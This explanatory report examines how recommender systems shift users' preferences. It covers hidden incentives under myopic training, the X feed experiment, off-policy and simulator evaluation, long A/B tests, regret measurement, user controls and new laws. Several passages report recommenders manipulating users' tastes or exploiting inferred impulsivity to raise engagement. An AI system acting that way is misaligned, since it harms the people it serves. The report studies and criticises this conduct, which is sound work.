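One response is to have the system maximize only the immediate reward, which removes its incentive to influence what users will want later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that, unlike prohibiting change, this lets users change their minds, for instance because of a good argument, without the system optimizing for that change. However, their experiments show that it is hard to make a system this short-sighted.

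In one test, a program chooses whether to "cooperate," which lowers its present reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. A program with γ at 0 should never cooperate, and simple ones rarely did. The researchers then added a common tuning method, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with duplicates of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate raised their own later rewards, so they scored well and were duplicated. With large groups of copies, the program often came to cooperate, although each copy was still trained only to increase its present reward.

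In a simulated news service, recommenders tuned this way became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. Platforms do something similar when they choose ranking weights through live experiments, as Meta does for Instagram. The model that scores each post may consider only immediate responses, but if engineers keep whichever version has the best retention after a month, the whole process optimizes over at least a month.

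Even without tuning, one standard algorithm with γ at 0 cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. It took a random action one time in ten and otherwise took the action that looked best. Its records therefore consisted mostly of cooperation that followed cooperation, which earned 0, and defection that followed defection, which earned −0.5. This made cooperation look at least as good, although defecting would have earned more at every step. In the same way, if a feed shows gossip mainly to people it has already accustomed to gossip, gossip will perform well in its data.

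Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that none could benefit from its own past influence. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work in the news service.

A system can also change users when it has no incentive to do so. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that assumes fixed preferences, although its users are drawn towards whatever it shows. The more it recommends the items it currently estimates to be best instead of trying others, the more it can polarise users. Making a system short-sighted therefore removes one reason for harmful shifts, but they can still happen, and the system loses the benefits of planning.

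### Whose preferences should count

If every policy changes people, the designer has to decide which version of the user should judge the result. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight answers and find a serious flaw in each.

| Standard for judging the system | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing users, as with Bob |
| Preferences at the end | Ignores everyone the user was before |
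| Preferences at the start | Can prevent people from growing |
| Preferences the user would have had without the system | Can't credit the system for improving on them |
| Current preferences, with no departure from the path the user would have taken anyway | Often allows only inaction |
| The next step only | Encourages clickbait and rules out planning |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
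| All the user's possible preferences, each of which must favour having the system | Often allows only inaction |

Relying on initial preferences can even change people against their later wishes. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

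Penalties have the same difficulty because they need a baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from what they would have been under a reference policy, and acknowledges that the right reference depends on the person's culture and stage of development. But a limit on distance treats a user who is discovering a love of chemistry like one who is being drawn into gambling.

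A random feed is also an odd baseline. In the simulations by Curmei and colleagues, mere exposure to random items pulls everyone towards the middle of the range, where they have no strong tastes. A system penalised for departing from that baseline would therefore be penalised for every strong taste it helped someone develop. Using initial preferences as the baseline has the opposite fault, since it protects whatever habits the app has already formed.

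The third position is to accept that a recommender can't be neutral and to choose openly among the changes it might cause. Pinterest already makes such a choice when it gives extra weight to pins outside a user's past interests, which a penalty based on initial preferences would discourage. This position is the most defensible, provided the choice rests on what users say both before and after a change. Someone who wanted to learn chemistry and is glad to have done so has endorsed the change both times. Bob endorses his change only afterwards, when the system has already altered his judgement, while the poet endorses his change only beforehand. Changes endorsed only once call for caution, and the forecasting method from 2022 is a reasonable way to spot them, but it is less suited to setting the objective because its baselines are too crude to train on alone.

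### Have deployed systems done this?

The best recent evidence that a live feed changes people is a seven-week experiment on X in the summer of 2023, in which the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4,965 people completed the experiment, about 1,200 of whom had been using the chronological feed. Among these 1,200, those who switched to the algorithmic feed shifted by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of political attitudes (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

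If people who switched to the algorithm had gone back to the chronological feed, the accounts they found through the algorithm would have kept shaping what they saw. The share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher in their feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This may be why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only turned the algorithm off, found no political effects. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

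Switching off a feed therefore doesn't show a designer what its users would have been like without it. A baseline for "natural" change has to come from people who have not yet used the algorithm.

The experiment does not show tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense. X's algorithm may have promoted conservative posts because they drew responses at the time, and changed opinions only as a by-product. The results give little support to the mechanism in the tampering simulation. The algorithm showed Democrats more conservative content too, but their views hardly changed, and hostility between the parties did not change. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

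Lasting changes in users' behaviour can also come from the recommender rather than from a change in their tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a randomised experiment on a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. People remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The study links this to the recommender, which had learned from their responses to the campaign and changed the mix of categories in their feeds. From the usage figures alone, someone could have concluded that the campaign had changed people's tastes.

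Two experiments provide evidence that a deployed feed shifts what people think and whom they follow, but neither tests whether a system learned to cause these shifts because doing so increased its reward. A platform could test this by randomly assigning new users to a one-step or a long-horizon version of the same recommender. It could then insert random videos into both feeds, as Kuaishou does, and compare how the two groups respond to them. The comparison would be fair because neither version chooses those videos. If the groups came to respond differently, the longer horizon would have changed the users, and the platform could ask them whether they were glad of the change.

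## Testing whether users are better off

Comparing a one-step feed with a long-horizon feed on real people would take months and expose them to any harm the feeds cause. Platforms therefore start by re-analysing old logs, which takes almost no resources, or by testing the feeds on simulated users, which takes only computing time. Live experiments need the most resources but can provide the strongest evidence. They show whether users are better off only if someone measures that as well as engagement.

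### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation uses records of what happened under an old policy to estimate how a new one would do. The basic method reweights the records. Suppose the old policy chose at random, showing a gossip clip on 800 of 1,000 visits and a language lesson on the other 200. The next day, 30% of the clip viewers and 50% of the lesson viewers were glad they had watched. A new policy would show each item half the time, so each clip visit now counts 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 times and each lesson visit 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 times. The estimated share of glad viewers is

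(240 × 0.625 + 100 × 2.5) ÷ 1,000 = 40%,

which is right, and nobody had to try the new policy. If the log held only clicks, the same sum would estimate clicks.

The old policy must sometimes have made the choices that the new one would make, a condition that *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) calls shared coverage. If the old policy never showed a lesson, we can't learn how people respond to lessons by weighting its data.

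Long sequences are harder because the weights multiply, as they do in training on old logs. A common rule of thumb estimates how many ordinary sessions the reweighted data are worth by dividing the number of sessions by the average squared weight. Here that average is 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.56 for one choice, and each further choice multiplies it by 1.56 again. A million sessions of ten choices are then worth about 11,500 ordinary sessions, and a million sessions of twenty choices only about 130.

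A designer who records everything that links one visit to the next can avoid much of this loss by estimating each step separately. But Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, point out that the data usually omit customers' beliefs and preferences, and that the variance of general methods then grows exponentially with the horizon. Their system for Uber's food delivery service estimates only the long-run effect of making late deliveries slightly more common. It compares what customers do after late and punctual orders, adjusting for how likely each order was to be late. This works if lateness is effectively random among orders that look alike. The method correctly predicted the results of long experiments in a simulated marketplace, but Uber keeps its real results confidential.

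A video platform could estimate the effect of slightly more gossip in the same way, by inserting videos at random, as Kuaishou does. The estimate would not apply to a feed with no gossip.

The outcome matters as much as the method. Matveev and colleagues rely mainly on off-policy estimates to show that their music recommender improves what they call long-term user satisfaction, but those estimates measure likes and listening within one session.

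### Benchmarks without delayed outcomes

Researchers outside the platforms rarely have logs of return visits, so many have tested planning methods on public collections of film ratings. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems*, checked whether planning could help on such data at all. For each of four collections, they trained a model to predict users' ratings, then used it to simulate users' responses as recommenders made 40 recommendations in a row.

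A greedy recommender, which always picks the film with the highest predicted rating, had the highest average reward on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, MovieLens 1M, it came within 0.01 of the best. As the researchers raised the discount factor γ from 0 towards 0.99, the reward from the reinforcement learning methods gradually fell.

Lee and colleagues then searched for better sequences, keeping the ten most promising at each step. Greedy choices earned between 98.4% and 99.8% of the reward this search found, so planning ahead could add almost nothing. The ratings in these datasets record immediate responses, and no user forms a habit or leaves because of a bad recommendation. The finding is therefore a criticism of the benchmarks, and planning may still help on a live feed. They recommend running the search on a dataset before using it, and always including a greedy baseline.

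Newer datasets are richer but still scarce. *INTENT* (2026) describes an audit of 101 public dataset releases for a benchmark that tests only next-item prediction. Of the sources selected for the benchmark, only KuaiRand, from Kuaishou, has both randomly shown items and explicit negative feedback. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) identifies only two large public datasets that track people's consumption for long enough to study feedback loops, and after filtering they contained 1,021 and 366 users. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds linked visits by 5,768 shoppers, with about ten sessions each. Its data include clicks and purchases, but not whether shoppers were satisfied with what they chose.

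Some researchers still use the old datasets. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) tests long-term performance partly on MovieLens 1M, using KuaiSim, a simulator first built from Kuaishou's logs. KuaiSim's rules determine when each simulated user leaves, so planning ahead can improve results, but the size of the improvement depends on those rules.

### Testing across rival user models

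A method that assumes a particular model of the user will usually succeed when tested on users simulated from that model. The greedy policy for tempted users and the paired recommender both passed such tests. These results show that the methods work if their assumptions are true, but not whether real people fit those assumptions.

A better test uses several models that explain users' behavior differently. For example, the designer of a policy that interrupts runs of similar videos may believe that people watch these runs compulsively, but viewers could also be absorbed in choosing a recipe, or bored and about to leave. All three models might fit the same viewing times. The table gives invented figures for the lasting value of a session.

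| Policy | Compulsive viewers | Absorbed viewers | Bored viewers | Largest shortfall from the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave runs alone | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Always interrupt | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Offer a choice after ten videos | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

A test on compulsive viewers alone would show that interrupting triples the value of a session. Across all three models, offering a choice is safer because its value is never more than 1 below the best policy's, although it is never the best itself. The designer should train each policy on one model's users and test it on the others', since retraining for every model would hide how much value is lost when the designer assumes the wrong model. Including users on whom recommendations have no lasting effect also helps, because if a planner beats a greedy method on those users, something other than planning explains the gain.

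Designers can discard models that predict new choices badly. In their 2022 simulations of preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues found that prediction error was a good indicator of how wrong the assumed choice rule was. A low error is weaker evidence that a model is right, because models with different assumptions about what users value can predict the same clicks.

Many simulators now use language models to play the users, and the choice of model affects the results. *SimRec* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only this model. Replacing Qwen3.6-Plus with Kimi-K2.6 put slightly more of the right items in the top 100, but the top recommendation was right 1.66 percentage points less often. Replacing Qwen3.6-Plus with GLM-5.1 improved every measure.

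Zhao and colleagues tested eight simulators against a real experiment on a large Asian shopping platform, comparing the simulated and real differences in click-through rate between the same two ranking policies. All eight correctly predicted which policy would have the higher rate, but their estimates of the difference ranged from 0.4% to 215% of its true size. The estimate was 71% for the researchers' own simulator, which was trained on real shopping sessions, and 158% and 215% for two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna. Predicting the direction of one experiment is weak evidence of accuracy, and nobody has shown that a simulator that predicts clicks accurately also predicts regret accurately.

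One of the eight, AlignUSER, reached only 2%. *AlignUSER* (2026) reports that, in an earlier test against 55 past experiments, its simulated users ranked recommendation strategies on a food platform more accurately than competing simulators did. Both results can be true because a simulator can rank strategies correctly even when its estimates of the sizes of their effects are badly wrong. The food test also measured pages visited, and the paper warns that social media feeds may require simulated users with longer memories.

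*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns that a simulator's small errors about how users respond can compound over time into wrong conclusions about their long-term welfare. It also warns that a system trained in a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's quirks.

### Reading a claim of "long-term user satisfaction"

A label such as "long-term user satisfaction" needs to be checked against the measure behind it, and LERL is an example. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) presents LERL as a system in which a language model picks categories of content and a reinforcement learning policy picks items within them. The paper concludes that LERL significantly improves long-term user satisfaction.

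The evidence for LERL comes from KuaiSim. The simulated user sees six items per round, and a session lasts at most 20 rounds. LERL does best on two measures, the number of rounds and the total reward, which is based on simulated clicks. The table compares LERL with DNaIR, the competing method with the highest total reward on both datasets.

| | Rounds per session | Reward per round | Total reward |
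|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRand, LERL | 17.2 | 0.72 | 12.3 |
| KuaiRand, DNaIR | 13.5 | 0.72 | 9.8 |
| KuaiRec, LERL | 16.4 | 0.64 | 10.5 |
| KuaiRec, DNaIR | 13.1 | 0.71 | 9.2 |

LERL's whole advantage comes from longer sessions. On KuaiRec, four of the eight competing methods earned more per round than LERL did.

Session length depends on a rule that Xia and colleagues added to the simulator, which takes one round off the user's remaining allowance whenever consecutive lists repeat a category. LERL uses its language model to avoid categories the user has recently seen a lot of, so it is well suited to keeping these simulated users from leaving. The same rule would make a user who wanted several recipes in a row leave sooner if they got them.

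The results support only the claim that LERL gets more clicks per session from simulated users who leave when categories repeat. That is a reasonable result for an algorithm designed to add variety. But the study didn't ask real users whether they were satisfied, and "long-term" means within one session. Xia and colleagues could test whether users are better off by changing the rule for when simulated users leave, and then by asking real users.

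### Live experiments that last long enough

Random assignment removes the need for a user model, but most live experiments are short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, whose experiments typically last between three days and three months. Participants agreed that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 Netflix experiments, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

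Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions, and designers who want lasting value will often test such changes. Facebook, for example, once limited notifications to the relevant ones. People spent less time on the service at first, but after a year they spent more time on it than the comparison group.

The size of an effect also changes over time. Novelty can exaggerate it at first. When Pinterest introduced notification badges, the gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. Effects on retention tend to grow. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half its long-run effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a test would measure about 15% of it after a week and 88% after three months.

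A holdout keeps a random group of users on the old ranking for months while other users get the new one. It needs careful upkeep because engineers keep changing the product during the test, and if the recommender learns from both groups, each group affects what the other sees.

The count must also include people who stop coming. As in the example of the increasingly moreish feed, longer visits by the remaining users can hide the loss of others. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, 2026) warns that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term, yet still lower total value because users have left.

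Platforms often try to save time by predicting long-term outcomes from early measures. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2024) argues that such predictions usually assume the early measures capture the entire long-term effect, which nobody can verify. A platform needs at least a few long experiments to check its predictions.

### Measuring regret and sleep

Even a year-long holdout measures only how people use the platform, unless the platform also surveys them. Each morning, it could ask a random sample from both groups whether they would rather have stopped earlier the night before, when they had meant to go to sleep, and when they actually did. It could check the answers against sleep-tracker data from volunteers. Both groups must get the same questions, because being asked can change behaviour.

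The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* did not include such questions, so it cannot show whether users were better off. In spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform tried to reduce late-night use. For a random tenth of its users, it slightly boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed, between 1 and 5 a.m. Use in those hours rose by 14.75% in the campaign week and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. The recommender had apparently learned to show some people more celebrity content.

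Such a result could mean that people lost sleep, or that those already awake found something better to watch. The study measured only time on the app, so it can't show how much anyone slept or whether they were glad to have stayed up.

### How many users a test needs

Effects on retention are often so small that even a large platform may struggle to detect them. A standard rule gives the number of users needed in each group:

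n = 16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of users who return and d is the difference to detect, as a proportion of all users. With the factor of 16, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose 80% of users return, and a new ranking raises this by a relative 0.02%, about the size of the weekly retention gain from Kuaishou's user-author system. Then d is 0.8 × 0.0002 = 0.00016, and

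n = 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.00016² = 100 million users per group.

Detecting a gain ten times larger would take only a hundredth as many users, or one million. If the test stops after a week, when only 15% of the eventual effect has appeared, it needs about 45 times as many users as it would to detect the full effect.

Earlier data on the same users can reduce these numbers. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, describe the usual method, called CUPED. If one group happens to contain more people who already visited every day, its retention will be higher whatever the ranking does. CUPED estimates this head start from behaviour before the test and subtracts it:

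adjusted average = group's average − θ × (group's earlier average − everyone's earlier average)

The best value of θ depends on how strongly earlier and later behaviour are correlated. If their correlation is ρ, using this value reduces the variance, and therefore the number of users needed, to 1 − ρ² of the original. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the 100 million users to 75 million, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces them to 19 million.

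The data used for the adjustment must come from before the test, or the adjustment may subtract part of the real effect. New users have no such data. When ByteDance estimated a single θ from both groups combined, about 0.1% of its experiments had standard errors more than three times as large as without adjustment. Zhang and colleagues recommend estimating a separate θ for each group.

Measuring regret directly may take far fewer people. If users regret 30% of their evenings on the app and a new ranking lowers this to 29%, the test needs 33,600 answers per group by the same rule. If 2% of people reply, the platform must ask about 1.7 million in each group. The one-point fall is only a guess, but a change meant to reduce regret should affect regret more than it affects return visits.

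### Results for different kinds of user

Suppose a new feed lowers the share of regretted evenings from 30% to 28% for nine users in ten. It raises the share from 50% to 60% for the remaining tenth, who had set limits on their own use. The average across all users still falls by 0.8 percentage points, so the feed looks like a modest success.

The sleep reminders had equally uneven effects. Only 18% of the treatment group had a reminder in their feed, compared with 2% of the control group. Among people who got one because of their assignment, late-night use rose by about 93%, compared with the 14.75% average. About a third of the sample never opened the app at night during the experiment, and their total use did not change. Grouping people by their habits before the experiment gave similar results. This check matters because a change can affect who falls into a group defined by behaviour during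 the test.

A designer concerned with short-term reward seeking should report results separately for people who set limits beforehand, late-night users, light users and newcomers. The designer could also group users broadly by habit weight and learning rate.

Small groups need larger tests. If limit-setters are a tenth of users, detecting a fall in their regret rate from 50% to 49% takes 40,000 answers from them in each arm, which means 400,000 answers per arm if the test surveys all users at the same rate. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual significance level, about one in twenty groups with no real change will appear to have one. Researchers should therefore name a few groups in advance and treat differences in any others as hypotheses for the next test.

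### Warning signs

| Warning sign | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| "Satisfaction" means clicks, watch time or session length | It is a result about engagement. |
| "Long-term" means within one session | It leaves open whether people come back, or are glad they came. |
| The comparison has no greedy baseline | The gain may come from better predictions instead of planning. |
| The method and the simulated users share the same assumptions | The method works if those assumptions hold. Look for tests on rival models. |
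| An off-policy estimate covers many steps and has no margin of error | A handful of sessions may have decided the result. |
| The test lasted only a week or two | The direction is probably right, unless the change concerned content quality. The size is uncertain. |
| The average covers only people who were still active | Recalculate it for everyone assigned to the group, counting those who left as zero use. |
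| A tiny retention gain comes from far fewer users than the rule requires | Treat it as luck or an overestimate, unless earlier data on the same users made the test more precise. |
| The result is a single average, or the groups were chosen afterwards | Some users may be worse off, and striking differences between groups may be chance. |
| Retention rose but nobody asked users about regret | The platform gained visits. Whether users gained is unknown. |

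## Giving users control and limiting what may be inferred about them

Users can try to correct their feed themselves by turning down what they don't want more of, even if the platform never asks what they regret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a theoretical paper by Ali Shirali, shows that whether this succeeds depends on how far ahead the user plans, so the people most drawn to immediate rewards have the hardest time.

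### Steering a feed by refusing

Shirali builds on the two selves in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. The deliberate self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and the impulsive self determines how long the user then stays. The algorithm wants as much engagement as possible but doesn't know what the user came for. The game runs as follows:

1. Each group of users with the same aim commits to a strategy, which is a probability of accepting each kind of item.
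2. The algorithm knows these strategies from its data. It starts a session knowing only how common each group is.
3. It recommends an item, sees whether the user accepts, and updates its estimate of which group the user belongs to.
4. It then recommends whatever promises the most engagement over the rest of the session.

Suppose someone opens a music app while working and wants calm music. They also love a certain singer, whose songs distract them. In this invented example, accepting one of the singer's songs leads to 6 songs of listening on average, and accepting a calm song leads to 3. The user values accepting the singer's song at 8 and accepting the calm song at 10. The app's other listeners came for the singer but will accept either.

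If a user accepts everything, the app gains nothing by playing calm music. Each accepted song by the singer brings twice as much listening as calm music does, so the user has to accept the singer's songs less than half the time to make calm music the better choice for the app. The simplest strategy is to refuse them all. The singer's fans never refuse, so one refusal is enough to distinguish the user from them, and every later recommendation is calm.

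With δ as the user's own discount factor, the two strategies are worth

refuse: 0 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10δ ÷ (1 − δ)

accept: 8 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 8 ÷ (1 − δ)

Refusing is better when δ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon of 1 ÷ (1 − δ) recommendations, which has to exceed

critical horizon = value of preferred item ÷ (value of preferred item − value of tempting item),

or 10 ÷ 2 = 5 here. Someone with a shorter horizon accepts everything. Over 100 recommendations, they gain 800, while a user who refused once would gain 990.

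The user would not have to refuse anything if the app opened with calm music, but whether it does depends on what other users want. Suppose the algorithm has a discount factor γ of 0.9. If the app offers the singer to a user who refuses, it loses 3 songs on that one recommendation. If it offers her to a fan, it gains 3 songs now and on every later recommendation, for a discounted total of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30. So the app will open with the singer unless people who want calm music outnumber her fans by at least ten to one. The model treats each session as a fresh start because the same person may want the singer tomorrow, so the user has to refuse again.

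### What an extra click changes

Shirali then adds a button that takes a little effort to press and brings the user no direct benefit, so pressing it signals strong disinterest. The user can now press the button and still accept almost half of the singer's songs. If a press reduces the user's payoff by 1, the user gets about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 while signalling, instead of 0. The critical horizon falls from 5 to 3.5.

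The table repeats the calculation for other values of the tempting item, with the preferred item still worth 10. The last two columns add present bias, which the model leaves out, for a user with a β of 0.5 who makes the decision when the item appears.

| Value of the tempting item | Critical horizon, no button | With button | No button, β = 0.5 | With button, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 | 3 | 2.4 |
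| 8 | 5 | 3.5 | 9 | 6 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 12.5 | 39 | 24 |

Horizons are longest when the two items are almost equally good. The user then loses little on each recommendation, so a long horizon does not necessarily mean serious harm. Present bias lengthens the horizon in every row, and the button shortens it without removing the difference between users.

Pressing the button also doesn't change what the app plays on its own. If the user pressed it and then accepted every song anyway, the app would infer what they wanted but still play the singer, because her songs would still bring more listening. The signal works only because the user also refuses half the time. Someone scrolling at midnight may press "not interested" and go on watching, in which case maximising engagement favours ignoring the press. To help that person, the platform has to treat a press as an instruction, even when it predicts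 that they would keep watching.

The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has access to every group's strategy. It leaves out content creators. Shirali cites studies by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues as evidence that real users try to steer algorithms, but does not measure any user's horizon.

### Controls that platforms already offer

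Time limits are the existing control with the best evidence, which comes from the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues. The phone enforced the limits regardless of what the feed recommended, so users didn't have to work around the algorithm. But a limit doesn't affect what users see in the time they have left, and people who don't foresee their lapses in self-control are unlikely to set one.

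"Not interested" buttons can change what the feed shows, but few people use them, as one would expect if each press takes effort now and improves the feed only slightly later. The analysis of Twitter's "See less often" button showed that feedback from those who do press also reveals little about everyone else.

A feed reset clears the history from which the system estimates a user's tastes. In the music example, it would return the app to its opening guess, which favours the singer. This would help someone whose old history misrepresents them but set back someone who had already steered the feed successfully. A reset may also fail to remove all the effects of past recommendations. In the experiment on X, users kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to, so clearing the ranking history alone would not have restored their earlier feeds.

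Only a minority of users want to switch off personalisation altogether. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, in which one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could. Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who sits on advisory councils at Meta, tried a chronological Facebook feed, found it boring and went back. He told Sataua (2026), in *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*, that the algorithm had been benefiting him in some ways. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, people on average wanted to see the chronological tweets slightly less than the algorithmic ones.

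If users can only choose between an engagement-driven feed and no recommendations, they can't choose what many would probably prefer, a personalised feed with a different objective. Magid suggests less aggressive recommendations that give more weight to the friends, communities and interests a person has chosen. A platform could offer this as a third setting and let people choose it for weeknights only.

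### One estimate, two uses

A platform could spare users this work by estimating who has trouble stopping and adjusting the feed for them. But it could use the same estimate to exploit those users. In the bedtime case, a platform that knows a user's β also knows how appealing a clip has to be to keep them up. A protective system would hold back clips above that threshold, while a system that maximises engagement would look for them.

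The people who build such models are aware of this. Xu and colleagues present AddictSim, which simulates individual viewers, mainly as a way to reduce addiction, but they add in their conclusion that the same mechanisms "can be leveraged to optimize platform growth".

They also conclude that rural and low-income users are more prone to addiction and need more protection, judging income by the price of a person's phone. The evidence is as weak as that for their claims about age and gender. Yet a platform that believed the result would have a list of poorer users who supposedly find it hard to stop, which both a health service and a gambling advertiser would want.

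Clinicians have good reasons to want this kind of behavioural data. In *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*, Eken, Solak and colleagues (2026) name impulsivity among the traits that make people vulnerable. They describe "just-in-time" interventions, which use data from phones and sensors to offer support when someone needs it. Occasional clinic visits are not enough because cravings and self-control vary too much from day to day.

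Errors in the estimate matter more for protecting users than for exploiting them. Posting records, for example, give only a very rough estimate of one person's learning rate. A platform that restricted people on such evidence would annoy many who needed no help and miss many who did. A platform that used it to target tempting videos would lose almost nothing when it was wrong about someone, and could still profit from a slight average gain over millions of users. Poor accuracy is therefore a reason to ask people before acting on their behalf, but it does not mean the estimate is harmless.

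### Consent, minors and limits on use

Asking for consent helps most if the platform asks before users are caught up in scrolling, and asks separately about each use of what it infers about them. Someone who agrees in the afternoon to have the app watch for late-night scrolling is planning ahead, but at midnight the same person may accept anything that lets the next video play. Agreeing to this protection also doesn't mean agreeing that the platform may use those inferences to shape adverts or notifications.

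Protections that require consent still miss people who don't foresee their lapses, because those people see no need for help. So some protection has to apply to everyone, and it should be mild enough that people who don't need it lose little. One example is offering users a choice after ten videos, the compromise in the earlier comparison of rival user models.

Laws protecting minors usually apply below a set age, but age is a crude guide to sensitivity because the learning rates of adolescents and adults overlap so much. An age rule helps privacy, because the platform needs to know only a user's age and doesn't have to infer anything about their psychology. However, adults may have to prove their age too.

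A purpose limit would let a platform use an estimate of impulsivity to show someone fewer tempting items, but never more. Banning the stored estimate would not achieve this, because a network that ranks videos by viewing history can learn that people with a certain pattern of late-night viewing will watch almost anything, without ever computing an impulsivity score. The limit therefore has to apply to what the system recommends. An auditor could compare the feeds of people who set limits on their own use with the feeds of people who have similar tastes but set no limits. If the first group gets more of the items that viewers tend to regret the next day, the platform would need to explain the difference, even if it stores no estimate of impulsivity.

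A system can often protect users from compulsive use without storing a trait about them. Eken and colleagues note that researchers increasingly describe vulnerability to behavioural addiction as a state that fluctuates rather than a fixed category. If a user set a bedtime of eleven and it is now one in the morning, with forty videos played in a row, the phone can offer to stop and then delete the record. This rule can't distinguish a compulsive viewer from someone who is ill and glad of the company, but both would get the offer, and the second person could dismiss it with one tap.

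Even a limit that users set themselves can reveal present bias, if people with that trait are more likely to set one. A platform that used these limits in its ranking or advertising would be using a safeguard to identify vulnerable users. Limits should therefore be stored only on the user's phone where possible. If the platform needs to know about them, for example to report test results for people who set limits, it should keep them out of the recommender's training data.

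### What courts and laws demand of the recommender

In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles held Meta and YouTube liable for running addictive apps that harm young users. Scientific American's *Do you think these social media apps are addictive?* describes the trial as the first of its kind to weigh social media's harms. The verdict imposes liability for past design, but engineers cannot determine from it which ranking would be acceptable.

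A case brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey could come closer to that. In August, the states were in court in Oakland, trying to prove that Meta designed Instagram and Facebook to keep young users hooked. Meta put the theoretical penalties at $1.4 trillion. Sataua lists infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendation systems among the features that Meta might have to restrict. Removing autoplay would not change the ranking score, but restricting recommendations would affect the objective or the data behind it.

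Some state laws already restrict the data platforms can use to personalize minors' feeds. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, both from 2024, bar platforms from ranking posts in a minor's feed using information about the minor unless a parent consents, with exceptions that include accounts the minor has chosen to follow. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of the California law while a trade group's challenge continued. These laws apply whatever the feed is designed to optimize, so a platform would generally need parental consent even if it used a teenager's history to find videos they would be glad to have watched.

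Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. The European Commission has gone further in two sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, which concern the platform's design. In February it objected to infinite scroll, which is mainly a feature of the interface around the recommender. In November it objected to rabbit holes, which are a matter of the recommender's output, so TikTok would have to detect when a feed is concentrating on a subject such as sadness or body image and then change what comes next.

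Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, and the law takes effect after a year. *My Feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), the government's statement on the draft, says that platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. Users over 16 can keep personalised recommendations or see only the friends and creators they follow. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) adds that the switch must be easy to find.

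A default setting lasts, so the user has to decide only once and can do so when nothing tempting is on the screen. If an app offers only a "Following" tab, it can return the user to recommendations at every visit, and they have to refuse again each time, as in the music example.

However, GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the choice determines which accounts supply the posts but leaves open how the platform orders them. A platform could therefore meet the Australian requirement with a following feed that ranks for engagement. Ranking matters even in a following feed, because Epstein and colleagues found that X's algorithm favoured values at odds with users' own even among posts from accounts they already followed. The minister has yet to settle detailed rules on which services must offer the choice and how the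 controls work.

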